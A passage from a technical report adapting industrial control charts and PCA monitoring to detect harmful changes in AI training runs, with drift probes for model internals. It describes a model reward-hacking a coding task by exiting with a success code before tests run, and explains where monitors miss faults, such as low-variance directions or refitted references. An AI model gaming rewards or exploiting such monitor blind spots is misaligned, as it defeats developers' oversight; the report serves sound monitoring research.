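Another remedy, described by Bersimis and colleagues, is to fit a time-series model and chart its prediction errors. If the model is right, the errors are independent and the usual limits apply. But the model also predicts most of a lasting shift. Suppose a signal has an autocorrelation of 0.9 and its mean jumps by one standard deviation. The first prediction error contains the whole jump, and every later one contains only a tenth of it. Because the prediction errors vary less than the signal, that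 tenth equals 0.23 of their standard deviation, but any chart will still be slow to detect a shift that small.

The developer could also measure less often. An autocorrelation of 0.5 between measurements 50 steps apart would fall to about 0.06 at 200 steps if it decays geometrically. The measurements would then be nearly independent, but the run would have only 100 of them, and a fault could occur up to 200 steps before the next measurement.

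Autocorrelation affects the reference data too. When the correlation between successive measurements is 0.5, 100 of them estimate the mean about as precisely as 33 independent ones. A short stretch of reference data can also vary much less than the run does, and limits computed from it will then be too narrow.

### Skewed signals

The chi-squared limit also assumes normally distributed data, and some training signals are probably not normal. A gradient norm cannot fall below zero but can occasionally be very large, so its distribution probably has a long upper tail. Taking logarithms often makes such a distribution more symmetrical, but it also shrinks the large values that might matter most. Smoothing also helps, because averages are closer to normal than single measurements.

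Another option is to take the limit directly from the reference data, for instance the $T^2$ value that only 0.27% of the reference measurements exceed. This needs no assumption about the distribution, but it needs many measurements. With 370, only one should exceed the limit, so the limit would depend on one or two extreme readings. Bersimis and colleagues mention simulating from a fitted distribution when there are too few measurements, but this again requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

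### Too many signals for the reference data

In practice, the developer has to estimate $\Sigma$ from $m$ reference measurements. For new measurements, Bersimis and colleagues give the limit

$$\frac{p(m+1)(m-1)}{m(m-p)}\,F_{1-\alpha,\,p,\,m-p},$$

where $F$ is a critical value of the F distribution. With 12 signals and a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, 100 independent reference measurements give a limit of about 38, compared with 30.1 if the covariance were known. Thirty give about 86. With 12 or fewer the formula has no answer, because the estimated matrix has no inverse.

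A set of $m$ measurements can vary in at most $m-1$ independent directions. The estimated variance in the remaining directions is zero, and computing $T^2$ would require dividing by it. A vector of 4,096 activations, even if recorded at all 400 measurements of the example run, would have no variance in at least 3,697 directions. The pilot runs proposed earlier have the same problem on a smaller scale, because ten branches are too few to estimate an invertible 12-by-12 covariance matrix for one moment in training. Pooling the 40 measurements from each branch would give 400 sets of deviations, but this works only if the correlations stay the same over those 2,000 steps.

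SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure* explains that highly correlated signals make the matrix nearly impossible to invert, even with plenty of measurements. Small errors in the estimate then cause large changes in $T^2$. The developer can drop signals that duplicate others, or use principal component analysis, described in the next section, to replace the signals with a few combinations of them.

A third remedy keeps every signal and adds a small constant $\lambda$ to each variance, replacing $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses this adjustment, called ridge regularisation, in one of eight detectors tested on a trained agent landing a simulated spacecraft. The adjusted matrix always has an inverse, but the chart becomes less sensitive, especially to readings that break the usual correlation. In the two-signal example, $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers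 the statistic for the reading (2, 2) only from 4.2 to 4.0, but halves it for (2, −2), from 80 to 40. The chi-squared limit no longer applies, so the developer has to set a new one from healthy runs.

### Reference data that already contain the fault

Faults in the reference data widen the limits, as Capezza and colleagues warned, and also shift the mean towards the faulty values. Suppose a fault moves one signal by five standard deviations. With clean reference data, its squared distance is 25, far above the limit of 9. If a tenth of the reference data contain the same fault, the mean moves by 0.5 and the variance rises from 1 to 3.25. The squared distance is then $4.5^2/3.25$, or 6.2, which is below the limit, so the chart misses the fault.

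*Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example with ten groups of ten measurements on three characteristics. The $T^2$ chart shows nothing unusual. A separate chart of the variation within each group flags group 10, and removing that group nearly halves the generalised variance, a measure of overall spread, from 17.1 to 9.1. When the $T^2$ chart is redrawn, group 7 lies outside the limit because the inflated variance no longer hides it.

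The usual remedy is to remove suspect measurements, recompute the limits and repeat. In the textbook's other example, which has 20 groups, removing groups 10 and 20 exposed group 6 as suspect too, and removing it left 17 groups. Each round leaves less data, and an engineer who discards every extreme reading will end up with limits so narrow that ordinary variation crosses them. The textbook therefore recommends investigating the cause of each point before removing it. An AI developer may not be able to find a cause, because a checkpoint can't be inspected the way a mechanical part can.

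Robust estimators reduce the influence of extreme values without anyone having to identify them. They need more data for the same precision and, like removing extreme values, they assume that most of the reference data are sound. Neither method will reveal a harmful trait that was growing throughout the reference period, so the developer still needs the fixed limit based on behavioural tests.

### A chart on a network's embeddings

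Malinovskaya and colleagues tested a chart that does not assume normally distributed data on the internal representations of a real network. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each image, they recorded an embedding, the 16 numbers computed in a layer near the output. They kept a reference sample of embeddings for each class.

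One chart uses data depth, a measure of how central a point is within a cloud of other points. One version, halfspace depth, is the smallest share of the reference data on one side of any plane through the new point. It falls from about one half in the middle of the cloud to about zero outside it. Another version is $1/(1+T^2)$. The chart ranks the new point's depth among those of the reference points and signals if it falls in the lowest 5%, so the false-alarm rate on the reference data is 5% whatever their distribution.

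The rate was far higher on new images. The researchers tried the chart on 10,000 test images from the same ten classes and on 400 images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, classes the network had never seen. The chart signalled for 73% to 93% of the 400 images, but also for 30% to 54% of the 10,000 test images, depending on the depth measure and the size of the reference sample.

Some of those false signals were useful, because the network had misclassified 958 of the test images and the chart flagged about 92% of these. But the chart never flagged fewer than 25% of the correctly classified images. The choice of reference data probably explains much of the excess. For each class, the researchers used the images that the network had classified most confidently, and a sample of only the most typical cases makes ordinary variation look abnormal. Leaving a fault in the reference data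 has the opposite effect. With 2,000 of the 5,000 training images per class as the reference, the chart flagged about half of the familiar test images. With 4,000, it flagged about a third, but detection of unfamiliar images fell from around 92% to 79%.

The choice of depth measure made little difference. With the larger reference sample, the version the researchers recommend flagged 31% of familiar and 79% of unfamiliar images, and the version based on $T^2$ flagged 34% and 79%. A chart of only the network's output confidence flagged 33% and 79%, so using the embeddings added almost nothing for this task.

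The network's weights were fixed and only its inputs changed, whereas during training the whole distribution of embeddings shifts even when learning is healthy. A depth chart with a reference sample from an early checkpoint would soon flag nearly every prompt. The reference sample would have to be made up of shifts between checkpoints in healthy runs, which are much scarcer than photographs. With only 100 such shifts, a depth chart could not achieve a false-alarm rate below about 1%, because a new healthy shift has about a 1% chance of being more extreme than all 100.

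## Fault detection with principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many correlated signals with a few weighted sums of them, called principal components. The first component is the sum that varies most in the reference data, among sums whose squared weights add up to one. Each later component varies most among those sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier components. A few components often account for most of the variation, so an engineer can chart them without inverting the full covariance matrix. A second chart covers the remaining variation.

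### From many signals to two statistics

The engineer starts with $n$ reference measurements of $p$ signals and standardises each signal, so that a temperature in hundreds of degrees does not outweigh a valve position between 0 and 1. The engineer then computes the covariance matrix of the standardised signals and its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains the $p$ weights of one component, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is that component's variance. The engineer keeps the $k$ components with the largest eigenvalues and puts their weights in the columns of a matrix $P$.

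For a new standardised measurement $z$, the component values are $t = P^{\mathsf T}z$, and $Pt$ is the best reconstruction of $z$ from those $k$ values. The two statistics are

$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \mathrm{SPE} = \lVert z - Pt\rVert^2.$$

$T^2$ measures how far the measurement has moved along the retained components, relative to their usual spread. SPE, the squared prediction error, is the squared size of the difference between the measurement and its reconstruction. If the engineer keeps all $p$ components, $T^2$ equals Hotelling's statistic from the previous section and SPE is zero.

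The limit for $T^2$ is the one given earlier for an estimated covariance matrix, with $k$ in place of $p$. For SPE, *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* fits a scaled chi-squared distribution to the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of SPE in the reference data:

$$\mathrm{SPE}_{\lim} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\,\chi^2_{l,\,1-\alpha}, \qquad l = \frac{2\mu^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

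Engineers choose $k$ by different rules. Some keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance, such as 90% or 95%. Others use parallel analysis, which keeps only components that vary more than the components of random data of the same size.

### A small example of each alarm

Suppose every pair among three standardised signals has a correlation of 0.9. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first component is the sum of the signals divided by $\sqrt3$, and it explains 93% of the variance, so the engineer keeps only that one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the limits are 9 for $T^2$ and 1.18 for SPE.

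The reading (3, 3, 3) gives $T^2 = 27/2.8$, or 9.6, and an SPE of zero. All three signals have risen together, as they normally do, but unusually far. The reading (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) gives a $T^2$ of only 0.27 but an SPE of 6.0, five times the limit. No signal has moved more than 1.5 standard deviations, but the third has fallen while the other two have risen.

A high $T^2$ means that the signals have moved unusually far in a familiar way, and a high SPE means that the usual relations between them no longer hold. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* notes that the SPE chart is usually the first to respond when a process goes out of control.

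Broken relations between variables are especially informative in a plant with automatic controllers, because the controllers can keep individual variables near normal during a fault. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, simulated the loss of one feed in the Tennessee Eastman plant. The controllers kept the main variables near their targets, and individual variables stayed within their 95% bands. Averaged over each run, SPE rose for the severe fault, while $T^2$ overlapped with its values in normal runs. The study had only ten runs per condition, and averaging over a whole run could hide a brief rise in $T^2$.

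### Finding the signal responsible

SPE is a sum of squared errors, one for each signal, so an engineer can draw it as a bar chart with one bar per signal, called a contribution plot. For the reading (1.5, 1.5, −1.5), the reconstruction is 0.5 for every signal. The errors are 1, 1 and −2, so the bars have heights 1, 1 and 4.

Suppose that only the third signal is faulty and that it should have read 1.5. The other two are correct, but together they are still assigned a third of the error because the false reading also lowered their reconstructions, an effect engineers call smearing.

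The amount of smearing depends on the matrix $C = I - PP^{\mathsf T}$. If ordinary variation is small enough to ignore, a fault in signal $j$ alone gives that signal a share $c_{jj}$ of the SPE, and the other signals account for the rest. The average of $c_{jj}$ over all signals is $(p-k)/p$, so keeping more components makes the smearing in the SPE plot worse. With 23 components kept out of 42, a faulty signal would account on average for only 45% of the SPE.

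Reconstruction-based contributions reduce this problem. For each signal in turn, the engineer calculates how far SPE would fall if that signal alone changed to its best-fitting value. With $e_i$ as the error of signal $i$, the result is

$$\mathrm{RBC}_i = \frac{e_i^2}{c_{ii}}.$$

In the example, $c_{ii}$ is 2/3, so the contributions are 1.5, 1.5 and 6. Changing the third signal from −1.5 to 1.5 removes the whole SPE, while changing either of the others can remove only a quarter of it. With one faulty signal and no noise, a non-faulty signal can never score higher than the faulty one. An ordinary contribution plot, by contrast, can give a non-faulty signal the tallest bar.

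*A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists reconstruction-based contributions as one of three families of contribution analysis. This method still produces some smearing, as the two values of 1.5 show, and the guarantee does not cover faults in several signals at once.

A plant engineer can also use knowledge of how the equipment is connected. *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics* (2002) combined data from normal operation with a map of which variables affect which, and this method detected and identified Tennessee Eastman faults better than PCA did. An AI developer has no comparable map of how a model's internal signals affect one another, so the contributions would be harder to interpret.

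### The Tennessee Eastman results

The Tennessee Eastman simulation has 21 programmed faults, including sudden temperature changes, a slow drift in the reaction and sticking valves. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) compared PCA monitors on all 21, using all 52 variables. The reference data were 480 normal measurements taken three minutes apart, and each fault lasted 800 measurements. The researchers set the alarm limits to give a false-alarm rate of 5%.

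They also tested dynamic PCA, which places each measurement beside the previous one and analyses the resulting 104 columns together. The components can then capture relations over time, such as a temperature responding three minutes after a valve moves.

The table shows the percentage of measurements that each monitor flagged. The versions with fewer components used both $T^2$ and SPE, and the versions with all components used $T^2$ alone. The bottom row is the average over the 18 faults other than 3, 9 and 15.

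| Condition | PCA, 12 components | PCA, all 52 | Dynamic PCA, 25 components | Dynamic PCA, all 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fault 3 (feed temperature, step) | 7.0 | 19.8 | 6.1 | 22.3 |
| Fault 9 (feed temperature, random) | 7.9 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 21.4 |
| Fault 15 (sticking condenser valve) | 10.6 | 26.9 | 11.1 | 36.6 |
| Fault 5 (condenser water temperature) | 32.6 | 100 | 34.5 | 100 |
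| Fault 16 (unknown) | 46.5 | 95.5 | 48.5 | 97.0 |
| Fault 19 (unknown) | 25.1 | 96.0 | 34.0 | 99.5 |
| Fault 21 (valve fixed in position) | 48.5 | 61.6 | 47.9 | 59.4 |
| Average of 18 faults | 78.5 | 94.9 | 80.0 | 95.5 |

With 12 components, PCA flagged more than 90% of measurements for 11 of the 21 faults. Adding the previous measurement made little difference on average. In a separate comparison, *Explainability* (2021) gives average detection rates of 61.8% for $T^2$ and 74.7% for SPE with 15 components, and 72.4% for dynamic PCA. PCA is particularly weak at detecting faults that start small and grow. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that dynamic PCA does not detect them much better than ordinary PCA. A CUSUM on the component values can detect them, but only a relatively long time after they begin.

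SPE detects some faults much more reliably than $T^2$. Lv, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Fault Detection using Projections of Mutual Information Matrix*, applied dynamic PCA to 33 of the plant's variables and recorded the two statistics separately. For fault 4, a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, $T^2$ flagged 11.6% of measurements and SPE flagged all of them. The controller compensates by moving the cooling valve, so the reactor stays near its usual temperature, but the valve position is unusual for that temperature.

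Both methods largely miss faults 3, 9 and 15 when they keep only the leading components. In *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021), PCA likewise missed 94% of the faulty measurements for fault 15. Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) leaves out all three faults, as is common, because earlier work found no observable change in the data's mean or variance. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* treats them as disturbances that the controllers handle, so they should not trigger an alarm. However, *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* reports detecting faults 3 and 9 with a non-linear form of PCA tuned with examples of faulty operation, which suggests that the data contain some trace of them.

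### What the small components contribute

For fault 19 in the table, PCA flagged 25% of measurements with 12 components and 96% with all 52. The extra 40 components vary least in normal operation, so the fault must have moved the plant mostly in directions that normally vary little.

SPE covers those directions too, but it sums the squared deviations without dividing each by its direction's usual variance. Suppose a fault moves the plant by five standard deviations in a discarded direction with a variance of 0.01. The shift adds 25 to the full $T^2$ but only 0.25 to SPE, where ordinary variation in the other discarded directions can easily hide it.

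Keeping every component can cause false alarms. The full monitors flagged 15% to 37% of measurements during the three faults that the controllers handle. For fault 3, their contribution plots marked several variables as abnormal before the fault had begun. This is probably because 480 correlated measurements do not estimate the smallest of 52 or 104 variances well, and $T^2$ divides by those variances.

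The contribution plots had problems with either choice. For fault 1, a change in the feed mix, the plots from the full monitors attributed the fault to variables that were operating normally. The plots from the monitors with fewer components missed the lasting change in a feed valve that was central to the fault.

### OperAItor, a current plant monitor

The November 2026 system *OperAItor* uses PCA to decide when a team of AI agents should look for a fault in a simulated plant. Its 42 features are 34 process measurements and the outputs of eight controllers. The controller outputs matter because they show how much correction the plant needs to keep everything else normal.

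The 3,040 reference samples cover more than one kind of normal operation, including production at 70% and 85% of the usual rate and temporary disturbances such as warmer cooling water. The monitor keeps 23 components, which explain 95.6% of the variance. For each statistic, the designers calculated a theoretical 99% limit and the value that 1% of the reference samples exceeded, then used the larger as the limit. For $T^2$, the theoretical limit was 42.1 and the observed value was 67.9. The theoretical limit would have raised too many false alarms even on the reference data, because the planned disturbances had made the data far from normally distributed. For SPE, the two values were close, at 4.78 and 5.07.

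Requiring three exceedances in a row before confirming a fault makes false alarms much rarer. If samples were independent and each had a 1% chance of exceeding a given limit, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. Autocorrelation makes the real chance considerably higher. The rule also delays detection by at least two samples, which is one minute in this plant and would be 100 training steps in the example run.

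In four tests, the monitor confirmed a biased pressure sensor after 1.0 minute, a loss of condenser cooling after 1.5 minutes and a failed pump after 2.0 minutes. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradual loss of capacity in a hydrogen valve. Neither statistic crossed its limit in the 15 minutes before each fault, but those periods total only an hour, which is too short to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% or less.

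The sensor fault shows that the two statistics can respond at different times. The false reading immediately broke the usual relation between the pressure sensor and the other measurements, which raised SPE. The larger rise in $T^2$ came at about minute 47 of the test, 32 minutes after the fault began, once the controllers had acted on the false reading and changed the plant's actual operating conditions.

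Diagnosis was less reliable than detection. In 20 other scenarios, a simple program compared the largest contributions, the active alarms and the state of the equipment with a catalogue of known faults. It ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios and among its top three in all 20. GPT-5 mini, a language model given the same kind of evidence, ranked a true fault first in 18. Most errors involved faults with similar early symptoms. These results depend on a catalogue of known faults, and none yet exists for training runs.

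### Applying PCA to a training run

For the 12 signals of the example run, PCA may add little to the $T^2$ chart already described. With 100 reference measurements, the developer has about eight per signal, close to the nine per variable in the Tennessee Eastman comparison. In that comparison, the full $T^2$ detected more faults than the reduced version. The developer should therefore probably keep all 12 components and check the false-alarm rate on separate healthy data.

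PCA is more useful for monitoring activations directly, because there are far too few reference measurements for a full $T^2$. The developer can instead compute $T^2$ for a few components and SPE for the rest. Applying the complete plant procedure to activations is a proposal, though later sections describe experiments that used PCA features to monitor fine-tuned language models.

The developer first has to choose the reference measurements. To capture how healthy training changes the model, each measurement should be the drift in activations between two checkpoints on the same prompts, averaged over those prompts. These measurements are much scarcer than activation vectors for individual prompts, which could number in the thousands from a single checkpoint. However, the main components of those vectors would describe differences between prompts, such as language or subject.

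Having few reference vectors makes the limit on squared prediction error (SPE) unreliable. With 100 drift vectors, 99 components reproduce all of them exactly, so SPE is zero throughout the reference data. Any new healthy vector would almost certainly have a positive SPE and exceed a limit computed from those zeros. Keeping fewer components reduces the problem but does not remove it. The developer should fit the components on some healthy runs and set the limits on others.

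### When the dangerous direction varies little

PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, which is a poor guide to danger. If a model answers honestly throughout healthy training, its activations may vary little along a direction that represents honesty. PCA would then discard that direction, even though the developer could need to detect movement along it.

SPE would still include the movement, but added to the variation along thousands of other directions. Suppose the discarded part of an activation contains 4,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 0.1. SPE then has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of about 9. A move of five standard deviations along one direction adds only 2.5. To raise SPE by three of its own standard deviations, the move would have to exceed 16 standard deviations along that direction. A developer with 4,096 activations and a few hundred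 measurements can't avoid this by keeping every component, as the Tennessee Eastman monitor could.

A dangerous change can be large. If harmful fine-tuning moves activations a long way, or in many directions at once, PCA may well detect it even if no one knows in advance what to look for.

The developer can also choose directions by how sensitive they are to change. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) does this for changes that affect only a few variables, and compares the method with monitoring the components that vary most or least. For a known danger, the developer can more simply chart the relevant trait direction as a separate signal, even if that direction varied little in the reference data. PCA can then cover changes the developer has not specified.

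### When learning breaks old relations

SPE is valuable because it responds to any sufficiently large break in the usual relations among variables, without requiring a list of possible faults. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the causes of faults 16 to 20 are listed as unknown, but PCA with 12 components still flagged 93% of measurements during fault 17 and 90% during fault 18. This matters for AI training because a developer cannot list every way a model might become unsafe.

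The argument against using this method on training runs is that training is supposed to change the relations between measurements. In an industrial plant, many of these relations come from physical laws. Liquid entering a tank has to leave it or raise the level, so if the measurements disagree, there is probably a leak or a faulty sensor. No such law connects a model's reward to the length of its answers.

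Suppose that, in the reference data for a coding task, reward and answer length rise together. The model then learns to write shorter, correct programs, so reward rises, length falls and SPE exceeds its limit. Reward and length would move the same way if the model instead learned to exit with a success code before the tests run, one of the loopholes in the experiments by Golechha and colleagues. If no other signal separates the two cases, SPE and the contribution plot will be the same, and someone has to read the programs to find out which happened.

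The developer can reduce false alarms by including many kinds of harmless training in the reference data, as OperAItor does with different production rates. But the wider the range of normal behaviour, the larger a harmful change has to be before the monitor flags it. If useful learning permanently changes a relation, SPE will stay high until the developer refits the components. Refitting can also make a harmful change part of the reference.

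A persistently high squared prediction error (SPE) is often enough reason to look for a broken part in an industrial plant. In a training run, it is better treated as a reason to examine the model's answers and run behavioural tests, because a break in the old relations between variables is weak evidence of harm until someone has checked what replaced them.

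## Signals that show that a model has changed

Some measurements show that a model has changed internally but not whether the change is harmful. Training already produces a few of them at every step, while others need extra computation at each checkpoint. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes seven such probes for models of up to 32 billion weights. They added about 9% to the compute used in an experiment, which for the example run would equal 1,800 extra steps.

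| Probe | What it measures | How often | Failure it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on neutral prompts | Drift in output probabilities | Every 25 to 50 steps | Unnoticed drift in general behaviour |
| Residual drift | Shift in each layer's activations | Every checkpoint | A lasting shift in representations |
| Routing entropy by layer | How evenly a layer uses its experts | Every checkpoint | Collapse onto a few experts |
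| Logit lens | The layer at which a prediction forms | Offline | Hidden shifts in how the model decides |
| Attention comparison | Which earlier tokens the model uses at key decisions | Selected checkpoints | None by itself; it offers clues to causes |
| Effective sample size | Whether answers come from too old a version of the model | Every update | Training on stale answers |
| Weight-change mask | How far the weights moved | Offline | Mistaken claims about the size of a change |

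The last column gives each probe's purpose, and none of the entries is a measured detection rate.

### The health of optimisation

Every training step already produces a loss and a gradient, so logging them takes almost no extra work. The gradient has one entry for each weight, and the gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The update norm is the same calculation applied to the change that the step makes to the weights. The two norms can differ greatly because training software usually shrinks any gradient above a set size, so the developer should record the gradient norm before the gradient is shrunk. In Verma's catalogue of failures, an update limit meant for a different algorithm gives an undefined loss and a gradient norm of a million at the first step.

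Loss is harder to interpret in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Many training methods sample several answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the loss can stay near zero while the model learns. Verma recommends watching the spread of rewards within each group instead. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, they all match the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

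Recording the largest activation in each layer also takes little extra compute, because the model computes all its activations anyway. Developers watch this value mainly to catch numerical failures. In one common 16-bit number format, for example, any value above 65,504 becomes infinite.

Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It usually falls during reinforcement learning as the model settles on answers that score well, but it can fall so far that the model stops producing alternatives. In Verma's experience, a learning rate of 0.00001 makes small models collapse in this way by about step 30.

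Mixture-of-experts models need a further signal. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If expert $e$ receives a share $f_e$ of the traffic in one layer, the layer's routing entropy is

$$H = -\sum_e f_e \ln f_e.$$

One model that Verma trained has 48 mixture-of-experts layers with 128 experts each, and the router picks eight experts for each token. A layer that uses all 128 equally has an entropy of 4.85, and a layer that always uses the same eight has an entropy of 2.08. If one layer collapsed from 4.85 to 2.08, the average over all 48 would fall by only 0.06, so the developer should chart the lowest layer's entropy as well as the average.

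### Drift in the outputs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For one position in a text, with $p$ the earlier checkpoint's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the current model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If the earlier checkpoint gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037. If the current model gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. The developer averages this over every position in a fixed set of prompts unrelated to the training task. This requires one pass of the current model over those prompts, plus either a pass of the earlier checkpoint or enough storage for its probabilities.

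Many reinforcement-learning recipes compute the model's KL divergence from a reference model on the training prompts and penalise the model for it. This makes the divergence a controlled variable, like a reactor temperature in the Tennessee Eastman plant, so it may stay near its usual value during a fault. Measuring the divergence on neutral prompts avoids part of this problem because the penalty does not act on them directly. If the penalty is too weak, Verma expects the divergence and the reward to rise together while test accuracy falls, typically within 100 to 300 steps.

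KL divergence can reveal faults that don't show in the generated text. To save memory, Verma tried generating answers with a compressed cache while training the uncompressed model. The output of such a setup can look fine, but the divergence between the two versions was 7.61, compared with a limit of 0.05, and they disagreed on about 40% of tokens.

A model can lose much of its accuracy while showing only a small divergence. Verma trained all 14 billion weights of a model for 200 steps, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. The KL divergence of its attention patterns was only 2.1 times that of a similar model whose accuracy had not fallen. That model had trained for half as many steps, so the difference would have looked unremarkable. A third model had almost the same divergence as the first but scored 35.0%. The test had only 30 problems, repeated two to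 four times per model, so the exact scores are uncertain. These divergences are for attention patterns, and output probabilities might have shown more.

Averaging can also hide a change. If the divergence is 2 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the mean is only 0.02. Recording the largest divergence on any single prompt would reveal the change and requires no extra measurements.

### Drift in the geometry of representations

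The simplest way to measure drift inside a model is to subtract each layer's earlier mean activation from its current one. Verma did this in two mixture-of-experts runs that used different remedies for routing collapse. In one run, the router stopped changing after a warm-up, the activations shifted in what Verma calls the inward direction, and validation accuracy was 55.5%. In the other, noise in the routing shifted the activations outward, and validation accuracy was 65.0%. Verma concludes that the direction of drift matters more than its size.

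Two runs are weak evidence for that rule, and the better run soon contradicted it. Its shift went from +0.059 at step 100 to −0.086 at step 125, while accuracy stayed high. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into its improved state. That may be right, but an engineer could not have known it at step 125 from the drift alone.

Other measures compare how a model arranges a whole set of prompts. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The engineer runs the same prompts through two checkpoints, puts the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per prompt, and subtracts each column's mean. In its linear form,

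$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, so drift is 1 − CKA. Directions with large variance dominate the result, as they do in PCA.

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes a measure called Shesha. For each checkpoint, the engineer computes the cosine distance between the model's activations for every pair of prompts, which gives 1,225 distances for 50 prompts. Drift between two checkpoints is one minus the rank correlation between their lists of distances. It is zero if the pairs keep the same order from most similar to least similar. A related version needs only one checkpoint. It splits the activations' coordinates into two random halves, computes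 the distances from each half and correlates the two lists.

Raju compared Shesha with CKA and with Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The main test used 23 pairs of models with up to 7 billion weights, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Raju gave each pair 200 prompts in four sets of 50. In further tests, Raju added random noise to embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, or altered language models by adding small matrices like those used in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little compute.

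| Test | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drift over the 23 pairs | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Rank correlation with lost accuracy, 26 embedding models under noise | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| False alarms when accuracy fell by less than 1% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 44% |
| Chance of ranking a damaged model above an undamaged one, LoRA tests | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

The paper also reports false-alarm rates of 6.5% for Shesha and 38.7% for Procrustes, without explaining the difference.

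Shesha and CKA have different scales, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, so a larger drift in Shesha does not show that it is more sensitive. Raju nevertheless describes it as nearly twice as sensitive because its average drift is nearly twice as large. The same problem affects the early-warning test, in which Shesha reached a drift of 5% before CKA in 19 of 26 models and tied in the other seven. With a separate limit for each measure, Shesha, CKA and Procrustes are almost equally good at distinguishing damaged models from undamaged ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Shesha still detects slightly more damaged models than Procrustes (90.2% against 85.4%). A control chart sets its limits from each signal's own reference data, so it would remove most of the other differences between the measures.

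Raju's explanation for the difference, that CKA ignores rotations of the activations and Shesha does not, is also doubtful. The version of Shesha that splits the coordinates is sensitive to rotations, but the drift tests compared distances over all the coordinates, and rotating every activation leaves those distances unchanged. The difference more likely comes from using ranks and cosine distances.

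The 23 pairs are more useful as a record of how far ordinary training moves a model. Shesha drift ranged from 10.3% to 41.6%, so a large value on its own is no reason for concern. Very different training histories can also produce similar drift. One pair did not involve instruction tuning but compared two versions of Pythia-1B, an open model, one of them trained on data without duplicates. Their drift was 10.6%, while instruction tuning moved one small Qwen2 model by 10.9%.

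These measures need only one pass over the prompts, so the developer of the example run could compute them every 50 steps. They can also show change after test scores have levelled off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared middle-layer activations between pretraining checkpoints of three models with about a billion weights each. In BLOOM-1B, grammatical accuracy stopped improving after 55 billion tokens of training, but the activations kept changing subtly until 341 billion. Raju points out that a single number for the whole arrangement cannot locate damage in one small part of it.

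### The local learning coefficient

A model may form new internal structure before its average loss changes much. The local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around their current values. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks in volume roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For one weight $w$ with a loss of $w^2$, the region is $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. For a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda$ is 1/4.

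The theory also suggests why learning can happen in abrupt stages. With $n$ training examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the smallest value of approximately

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 10, and another has a coefficient of 60 but a loss lower by 0.01. The first wins until there are about 55,000 examples, and then the preference switches to the second. Gradient-based training is not Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy.

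To estimate the coefficient, the engineer starts at a checkpoint and takes many small gradient steps, with added noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss above the checkpoint's loss over these steps, multiplied by a constant. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights, and uses plateaus in the smoothed curve to divide training into five stages.

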